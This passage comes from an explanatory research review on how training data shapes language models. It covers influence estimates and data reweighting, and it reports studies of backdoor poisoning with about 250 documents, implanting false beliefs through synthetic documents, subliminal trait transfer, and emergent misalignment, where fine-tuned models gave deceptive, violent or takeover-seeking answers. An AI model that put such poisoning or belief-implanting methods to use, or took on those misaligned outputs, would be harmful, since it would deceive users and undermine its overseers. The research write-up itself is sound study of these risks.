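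Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models before testing influence estimates. They removed every sentence in which they could detect a given property, then retrained to check that the models had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether influence estimates on the full model would identify those sentences. Their GPT-2-type models learned from between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. At the largest size, filtering lowered accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, from 86% to 54%.

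They then ranked each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct test sentence than an incorrect alternative. With the best of three approximations, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the target property for phrases like "there are few cars", compared with up to 51% for words that need a negation and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". An ordinary word-matching search scored 100% on the reflexives. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is wrong, because the researchers' definition of relevant evidence may be too narrow.

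Facts were harder, with a best score of 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, two-thirds of one method's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, such as Paris without France. Deleting the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts with support in Wikipedia by a surprisingly small 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but the net loss was only about 100, so it must also have got some 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers, because a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to answer "Warsaw" instead of "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. But each model had a single seed, and the two models in a pair were trained on their data in different orders. Some of the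 gains and losses could therefore be ordinary seed variation, and single runs can't separate that from the effect of filtering.

### Changing an example's weight or its content

The mean of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 is 2. The middle number has no influence on the mean, in the sense that deleting it or counting it twice leaves the mean at 2. But changing it to 12 raises the mean to 4.

The influence formula can estimate the effect of rewriting an example, but only by comparing the new version's influence with the old one's. A ranking of the existing examples gives no information about the new version, whose influence depends on its content. In a neural network, the change may also be too large for a first-order estimate, especially when many examples are rewritten together.

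In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change in four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They looked at whether a fine-tuned model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by influence, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

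Deleting or upweighting the examples selected by influence scores gave unstable results, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses as refusals reliably made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made them decline less. A stronger effect from rewriting is unsurprising because it adds new instructions about the behaviour that the test measures. But rewriting random examples in the same way had a much smaller effect, so the influence scores did help to locate useful examples, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting or upweighting them. The advantage over random examples was not uniform, and the effect of rewriting examples that supposedly encouraged refusal often faded later in training.

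Dai and colleagues also deleted about 2.5% of their data and found consistent effects. The results may differ because Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so the deleted sentences were missing throughout training, whereas Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned a great deal from other data. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time with the same method and enough seeds. Retraining on deliberately reweighted data, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet did with their reward model, gives a more direct test of susceptibilities.

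### Is the response itself reproducible?

A prediction about one network is useful only if that network would respond in roughly the same way each time. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this with a one-layer transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 97. Truong tripled the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, for 200 steps and then restored it. He continued training from each of 114 saved checkpoints three times, with different random batches each time. Each time, he trained one copy with the temporary increase and one without, on identical batches, and measured the difference in the logarithm of their test losses.

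After 500 steps, the variance between checkpoints was 0.1334, and the variance between repeated continuations of one checkpoint was 0.0094. The checkpoint accounted for 0.934 of the total variance, the same kind of ratio as ρ above. This share fell to 0.594 after 1,000 steps and 0.531 after 2,000. Differences between checkpoints remained, but the variance from the randomness of continued training had grown much faster.

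Truong then tested whether a network's internal properties predict how it will respond. He computed 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, representations and gradients. Within a single run, they helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than others. To test them across runs, he used them to pair checkpoints from independent runs that should respond alike. Matching on the descriptors as well as the size of the weights and the losses reduced the average mismatch by 16.1%, compared with matching on those simpler measures alone. But when he shuffled the part of the descriptors that the simpler measures could not predict, the median improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real descriptors. The test would have detected a much stronger relationship but could have missed a weak one.

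The study covers one small task and perturbs the optimiser instead of the data. It is still relevant to the measurements in the previous section, because a quantity that tracks responses within one network may not mean the same thing in another. Susceptibilities come from sampling around a single trained network, with no repeated continuations to compare. The main components recurred across Baker and colleagues' four seeds, which is encouraging. This shows that the measurements are repeatable, but not that retrained networks would respond as predicted.

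## Can training data be chosen to produce a particular internal structure?

A susceptibility measures how part of a network would respond to a given change in the data. One can also start from a desired response, such as a stronger induction circuit, and work out which change in the data should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

### Solving for the data

Let dμ be a list of the changes we want in the posterior averages of several observables, and dh a list of changes in the weights of the training examples. To first order, and apart from a constant factor,

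dμ = χ dh

where χ is the response matrix, now arranged with a row for each observable and a column for each example. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings give the same response. Patterning picks the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes in weight:

dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. If no reweighting can produce the target exactly, the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of the reweightings that come closest to it.

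Suppose we have one observable for each of two attention heads, and two kinds of text whose weights we can change. Let χ have the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so that the heads respond almost alike. To raise both observables by 0.1, we increase both weights by 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. To raise the first observable by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1, we have to add 1 to the first weight and subtract 1 from the second. If both weights start at 1, this doubles the first kind of text and removes the second from training.

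If all four entries were 1, the heads would respond identically to any reweighting. For the target (0.1, −0.1), the pseudo-inverse would give no change. For the target (0.1, 0.1), any two changes that add up to 0.1 would work, and the pseudo-inverse would give 0.05 for each.

In general, χ breaks into modes, each linking a pattern in the data to a combination of observables with some strength σ. Moving the observables one unit along a mode takes a reweighting of size 1/σ. In the example, the strengths are 1.9 and 0.1, so separating the heads takes a reweighting 19 times as large as moving them together.

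Weak modes therefore cause two problems. The linear rule holds only for small changes, and removing half the text is a large one. A target twice as large would require a weight of −1. Errors in χ also matter more along weak modes. If the true value of the 0.9 entries is 0.95, the reweighting (1, −1) separates the heads by only half the intended amount, while the reweighting that raises both is off by less than 3%. One remedy, ridge regularisation, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ) for some small λ. With λ = 0.01, this halves the reweighting along the weak mode and hardly affects the strong one. Wang and colleagues mention this option but use the plain pseudo-inverse for their reward model.

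### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

In the three-million-parameter transformer from the earlier susceptibility measurements, the second component of the response matrix links repeated sequences to the induction circuit. When the target lies along a single mode, the required reweighting is that mode's data pattern. Wang and Murfet therefore computed each token's score on this component in the trained network, then trained new networks from scratch, using the scores to weight each token's loss.

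Tokens with scores below −2, many of which complete a repeated sequence, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. A token with a weight of 0 still appeared in the text, but the network was not trained to predict it.

Wang and Murfet trained four networks with different seeds in each condition, for about 20,000 steps. They scored each head by how closely its attention matched that of an induction head. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed sooner than in the unmodified networks and ended with higher scores. The unmodified networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern.

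The reweighting also had effects beyond the circuit. The suppressed networks responded differently to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet plotted the loss of one suppressed network, and that network did worse on the original data than networks from the other conditions.

This is good evidence that practice predicting these tokens helps cause the circuit to form. It is weaker evidence that the equation was needed to find the tokens, because someone who already knew what induction heads do could have searched the text for repeated pairs of tokens. Wang and Murfet do not report comparing their method with such a search or with reweighting random tokens. Computing enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. The susceptibilities also came from a network in which the circuit had already formed, and the linear rule describes only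 small changes around that network, not the whole course of training.

Wang and Murfet also edited the text by hand, without using the equation. In a plot that placed tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, space characters formed a separate fin, ordered by how many spaces came before them. They then reduced runs of spaces to single spaces and retrained, and the fin broke up. In another version, they replaced about half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a similar fin appeared for brackets. This suggests that data can create new organisation as well as remove it. However, the new plot used the edited text, and the original network might also have arranged those long runs in a fin.

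### Nesting or counting

In the bracket task described earlier, the strings have up to 40 brackets, and the training data omit those with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. When tested on the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 1 and one that counts scores close to 0.

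Since the two solutions have the same loss, one can promote nesting by lowering the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution and raising that of the counting solution. Wang and Murfet show that if the susceptibilities of the two solutions are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the pseudo-inverse takes a simple form:

dh ∝ χ^count − χ^nest

Each string thus gains weight to the extent that it raises the counting solution's coefficient more than the nesting solution's. Wang and Murfet measured this difference for 1,024 training strings, using the three networks with the highest test scores and the three with the lowest.

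Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()()))). These strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, so adding more of them should favour counting. "Almost equal" strings have two more of one kind of bracket than the other, and their closing brackets tend to outnumber the opening ones partway through. These strings raised the coefficient of the counting solution, so adding more should favour nesting. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the new examples do not directly teach either rule.

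Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 almost-nested strings and put two copies of each into the training set of 200,000, in place of randomly chosen incorrect strings. They made a second dataset with four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten data orderings.

| Training data | Average test score | Change in learning coefficients |
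|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, much more for nesting |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is far outside the variation across seeds in the original condition, where some networks learned nesting. The effect of the almost-equal strings is less certain. Even if every network scored exactly 0 or 1, the difference of 0.187 would be about 2.7 standard errors if the runs were independent, but they share ten seeds and ten orderings.

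The learning coefficients, which Wang and Murfet estimated for 15 of the original networks, show that the almost-nested strings worked for the predicted reason. The almost-equal strings also shifted the balance in the intended direction, but they were supposed to do so by making the counting solution more complex. Instead, they made both solutions simpler, and the nesting solution much more so. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the linear rule to hold, which is plausible because the new strings made up over a third of the dataset.

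There was no control dataset with other near-miss strings. The two altered datasets are partial controls for each other. They moved the results in opposite directions, so adding artificial strings cannot alone explain the effect. But each prediction had only two possible outcomes, so getting the direction right twice is a fairly weak test of the theory.

### Reducing a reward model's bias towards length

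Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a much larger network, their nine-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. Their observables use test questions from RM-Bench, which pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On the easy split, the better answer has the more elaborate style. On the normal split the styles match, and on the hard split the worse answer is more elaborate.

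The original reward model scored 87.6% on the easy split and 42.4% on the hard split, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues chose a target that raised the easy loss and lowered the other two, and gave training pair j the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ† dμ)_j

where α sets the strength of the change. After retraining, accuracy on the hard split was 14.2 points higher and accuracy on the easy split 14.0 points lower, averaged over five seeds. The overall score fell by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4.

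This trade would make sense if the model scored an answer by judging its content and then adding a bonus for length. Cutting the bonus would help when the worse answer is longer, hurt when the better answer is longer, and make no difference when they are equally long. The results roughly fit this picture. The gap between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17, but accuracy on the normal split fell by 1.5 points, so there is no sign that the model became better at judging content. Reducing the bias can still be worthwhile, because a chatbot trained against the reward model can learn to write longer answers if length earns a large bonus.

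The patterning weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with the difference in length between the preferred and rejected responses, so they were not just a measure of length. Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting by length alone, at a strength matched to the patterning weights. In a single run, this raised hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered easy accuracy by 41. The score on the separate RewardBench 2 test fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the patterning weights. They did not tune the strength of the length reweighting, and a gentler version might have done better.

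The intervention was far outside the range where the linear rule is reliable. The requested changes in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of the weights were negative. Wang and colleagues handled a negative weight by swapping the labels of the preferred and rejected responses. This pushes the model in the intended direction, but not with the strength the formula requires. If the model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher, for example, the push is e² (about seven) times as strong as it should be. Wang and colleagues say that the calculated direction was useful for an intervention this large as an empirical finding, not because the theory predicts it.

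Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench to define the target, help select it from several candidates, and measure the result. RewardBench 2 has separate questions, but they consulted it too when choosing the target, so no test set was fully independent of that choice.

### Tracing the safety side effect

The worst side effect was on questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A helpful answer to such a question counts as better than a refusal. Accuracy on the easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

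Among 74,508 training pairs, Wang and colleagues found 2,112 of the same kind, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27. For the 27% with negative weights, retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal. Length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight, judging by other pairs with a similar difference in length.

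They then set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained with five seeds. The drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on the hard split stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is strong evidence that reweighting these pairs caused most of the damage. Restoring the weights of 2,112 other heavily reduced pairs would have been a good control.

A more detailed target, with separate losses for five types of question, largely avoided the problem, but it had a smaller effect on the hard split and lowered RewardBench 2 performance more. Wang and colleagues also used the weights from the nine-billion-parameter model to train other models, without computing new susceptibilities. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

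| Model and target | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, three losses | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, three losses | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three losses | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

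The weights worked almost equally well on Gemma 2 models that differed in size by more than a factor of ten, so they must capture more than the quirks of one trained network. But their effect on Meta's Llama was small and uncertain, with a standard error of 1.6 points on the hard split. If the weights reflected only the preference data, they should have worked about as well on Llama.

### Tracing attention heads to training examples

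In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues use influence functions to rank training examples by how much each one should improve a single head. With only one observable, patterning does much the same thing, because the pseudo-inverse changes each example's weight in proportion to its effect on that observable. The pseudo-inverse is more useful for changing one observable while holding others steady.

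Chen and colleagues tested their rankings on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They removed or duplicated the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, during the period when induction heads normally form, and kept the original seeds and data order. Removing these examples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to an equal number of random examples had little effect. Results were similar for previous-token heads.

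The most influential examples were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless repeated strings. Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others in the same network. Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate new examples. Adding this artificial text during training raised the induction scores of four models by 10% to 16% by the end of the training interval. For the largest model, patterns from the 14-million-parameter model worked better than patterns from the model itself.

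However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether Chen and colleagues removed or duplicated the examples. Even when they randomly excluded 95% of the examples during part of this period, the induction score still rose. They conclude that the influential examples change how fast the heads form, and that the capacity to form them comes from the data as a whole. Wang and Murfet, by contrast, almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming by removing the loss on repeated sequences throughout training. The results are compatible if induction heads can form from many different examples, because a temporary or partial removal would then only delay them.

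When the induction heads changed, the models' use of context changed in the same direction. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that the heads support the use of context. But repetitive text could also teach a model to use context in other ways, so altering the data could change the use of context without acting through the heads. They acknowledge that such confounding remains possible.

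### Is the calculation responsible for the effects?

These experiments show that changing the data can change what a network learns, because the researchers altered the data and retrained. Researchers directly measured a known internal mechanism only in the first experiment and the attribution work. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet inferred the algorithm from the networks' answers. The reward-model study shows a change in behaviour, but Wang and colleagues did not examine which internal mechanisms had changed.

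It is less clear how much of the success comes from the calculation. Assigning the same spread of weights to random examples would show how much any reweighting of that size changes the network. Testing a simple, common-sense rule with a carefully tuned strength would show whether using susceptibilities works any better. It would also help to repeat the whole procedure with susceptibilities from a reward model trained with another seed, since the five seeds in the reward-model study repeat only the retraining.

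The patterning studies also mostly test the direction of a change and not its size. The reward-model results allow a rough check of size, because Wang and colleagues tried a second target, in which the easy loss would rise by twice as much as the hard loss fell. With five seeds, easy accuracy fell by 6.8 points and hard accuracy rose by 9.2. Both changed in the intended direction, but the larger change was on the hard split instead of the easy one. Accuracy need not change in proportion to loss, so this does not refute the linear rule. A better test would apply several much weaker reweightings and check whether the losses change in proportion to the strength of the reweighting.

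## When does a small change in the data alter a model broadly?

To first order, a model's response is proportional to the share of new data, but the constant of proportionality varies enormously from one kind of data to another. A few examples can matter a great deal when they are the only evidence on some question, like the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital records. They can also matter when they point to a hidden cause, such as the kind of person who wrote the text, that bears on many other predictions. (A small change can also tip the balance between two competing solutions, as in the free-energy calculation.)

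### A constant number of documents

Suppose a model learns what follows a certain phrase by counting. If k documents follow the phrase with one continuation and c documents follow it with others, the model gives the first continuation a probability of k/(k + c). For an ordinary phrase, c grows with the corpus, so k must grow too to keep the probability the same. If the phrase occurs only in those k documents, c is zero and the probability is 1, whatever the size of the corpus.

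Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. This held at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 would make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

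The documents plausibly have this effect because ordinary text contains few examples that contradict what they teach about a rare trigger. This explanation doesn't account for the possibility that the network forgets the documents during the rest of training. The effect is also narrow by design, because a backdoor is meant to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged.

### Working out a city from its distances

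Examples have broader effects when they concern something the model already connects to many other things. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these five cities and other well-known ones. Every named city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so no single example revealed which city a label stood for. The researchers trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples, and then asked them to identify the five cities.

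On average, the models named the correct city 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning data mentioned neither countries nor food. Swapping the place names in the questions gave much lower scores, so the models were not just naming famous cities. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them essentially failed. Fine-tuning had apparently linked each new name to a place the model already knew.

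In a related task, a learner must decide whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and each flip is only weak evidence. The learner should multiply the odds of 0.8 by 8/7 after each head and by 2/3 after each tail. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. They could still tell which coin 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models had trained on from the probabilities the models gave to the two values.

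However, this kind of inference was unreliable. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than the baseline did but still performed poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. All the datasets were artificial and focused on a few hidden quantities, whereas ordinary training text would scatter such clues among much irrelevant material.

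### From insecure code to threats of violence

The hidden cause can also be a fact about the author. Suppose malicious people write 1% of all programs and are three times as likely as others to leave a security hole in a program. If ten programs by the same author all have security holes, the odds that the author is malicious rise from 1:99 to 3¹⁰:99, or about 600:1. A learner that used this conclusion to predict the author's views on other subjects would change those predictions too.

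Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect of this kind, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

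The controls favour an explanation based on the intent of the code's author. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A well-meaning author would also write insecure code for a class, so the educational dataset contains little evidence of malice. A later experiment by Betley's group suggests that even harmless data can change a model broadly. Models fine-tuned on archaic bird names sometimes took on a persona from the period of the names, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

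Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. They also tested 12 open models, comparing versions trained on 5,400 examples of insecure code with versions trained on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

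Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both random seeds, and three others showed it with one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average gap was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. The effect generally grew with model size. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports producing misaligned answers in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, using harmful medical, financial and sporting advice as well as code. There is probably no fixed size below which models are immune.

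The broad change also came late. In the runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill, on average, by the last saved version that showed no significant gap in alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early. Some misalignment may have started sooner, because a gap can be real before it is statistically significant. The delay shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly hostile. Inference about the author could still explain the change, because further training keeps adding evidence after the model has mastered the task, but it does not obviously predict the delay.

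### A persona, or similarity to the training data?

Another explanation is that the model already has an internal direction for a malicious persona, perhaps because it learned to predict villains' words during pre-training. Fine-tuning then only needs to move the model along that direction, which affects its answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for a version of this. This explanation is compatible with inference about the author, since the shift could be how the network carries out that inference.

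Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets often change in similar ways, which is evidence for a shared direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice. In one model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. However, the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04, and subtracting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse.

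Li and colleagues propose instead that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts farther from the centre tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged the harmfulness of answers over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. For the advice datasets, prompts closer to the centre also tended to be more open-ended, which may itself make harmful answers more likely.

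The format experiments are more convincing because they changed the data. Rewriting harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. When a model was instead instructed to play an evil character, its harmfulness was unrelated to distance. Fine-tuning therefore did not simply make the model play the same character for every prompt.

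A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for this narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no run that was clearly better aligned at the same training loss. This suggests that training favours the broad solution, though they may have missed a narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured misalignment rate shifts substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers, and it treats the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

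### How deeply can a false fact take hold?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how widely a single altered fact spreads. For each of 24 false facts, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The change was small only in that it concerned one fact, since the synthetic documents made up half the fine-tuning data.

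The researchers measured belief by what the model did. The model used the cake temperature when writing code for a smart oven and adjusted its estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. It also kept to the plausible false facts during a four-turn debate with another model and when instructed to answer from first principles. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. Some of the spread may have come directly from the documents, which described a world where the fact was true and included its likely consequences. The effects spread less widely when the documents were simple paraphrases of the same description than when they were more varied.

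Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This fits the idea of competing evidence, since pre-training contains few documents about whether a particular golfer rejected an offer but a vast number that depend on ordinary gravity.

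Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a classifier catches a falsehood, the model may not doubt it, because the classifier could be detecting the stylistic quirks of the synthetic documents.

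Prompting had shallower effects. A system prompt could make the model use a false fact, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to adopt facts from its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts under pressure more readily than 25 models that were each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents.

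### Numbers from a model that loves cats

Except for the backdoors, the examples so far all had a visible connection between the data and the broader change. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect with no visible connection, which they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. They then trained a student, a second copy of the original model, on about 10,000 of these lists without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

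The numbers contain no references to cats, but the student's parameters still depend on the teacher that generated them. A teacher with a different preference would have generated different numbers, and training on those would have produced a different student.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, using five fine-tuning seeds for each trait. When the preference was for a politician instead of an animal, Donald Trump appeared in about 78% of a Qwen student's answers, compared with 0.06% of the control's. But training on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen students less likely to name those animals. Gemma students showed a weaker effect than Qwen students, and Ministral students showed hardly any. Teachers also passed on their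 preferences through chess moves, though less strongly.

### Why imitation can transmit a trait

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical argument for a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters, w₀. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, so that its parameters become

w_T = w₀ + εu, with u = −∇L_trait(w₀)

Here L_trait is a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. Let f(x, w) be the model's outputs on an input x, and J(x) the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters at w₀. On any input, including a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs have changed by about εJ(x)u.

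The student now takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The step is

Δw = ηε E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] u

and to first order it changes the trait loss by

∇L_trait(w₀) · Δw = −ηε E‖J(x)u‖²

This can never be positive, so imitating the teacher on any inputs moves the student towards the trait or leaves the trait unchanged to first order. The usual loss for language models gives the same sign.

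As a small example, take a model with two parameters, both initially 0. Its output on number tasks is w₁ + 0.1w₂, and its liking for cats is w₂. Training the teacher to like cats raises w₂ to 1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student that takes a step of size 1 to match this output moves to (0.1, 0.01), so it now likes cats slightly. In a student of another design, the number output might be w₁ − 0.1w₂. The same training would move it to (0.1, −0.01), and it would like cats less. The argument fails without a shared starting point because the parameters that affect the numbers may then affect the trait in any direction. (Reordering the teacher's hidden units would make no difference, since the student trains only on the outputs.)

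The proof covers only one training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on images of handwritten digits. The networks had ten outputs for the digits and three others with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on random noise. Across 100 seeds, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

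The student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075, about four times the typical size for two random directions in a network with about 270,000 parameters. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each gradient, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The intervention blocks any first-order gain by construction, but the result shows that the students could imitate the teacher without learning the digits, and that higher-order effects were too small to teach them the digits.

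In most language-model experiments, the teacher gets the trait only from its prompt and its parameters never change, so the theorem does not apply directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to relate the theorem to these experiments. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector. If a small change in the parameters can reproduce the prompt's effect, the student can move towards that change.

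### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences rarely transmitted a trait between different base models, which is consistent with the argument. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar failure with a skill. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

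Newer experiments show that a shared initialisation is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their initial weights, the order of their pre-training data, or the text itself. For each type of pair, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The table gives the median gain in probability among those students only, so the typical gain among all students was smaller.

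| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
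| OLMo, different initialisation, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these rates were significantly above chance. Sharing the initialisation helped considerably in Pythia, but in OLMo sharing the pre-training text helped at least as much, possibly because models trained on similar text form some of the same accidental links between numbers and animals. Transfer can also be weak when the teacher and student start from identical parameters. This happened when both came from the same early stage of Pythia's pre-training, even though the teachers had a strong preference.

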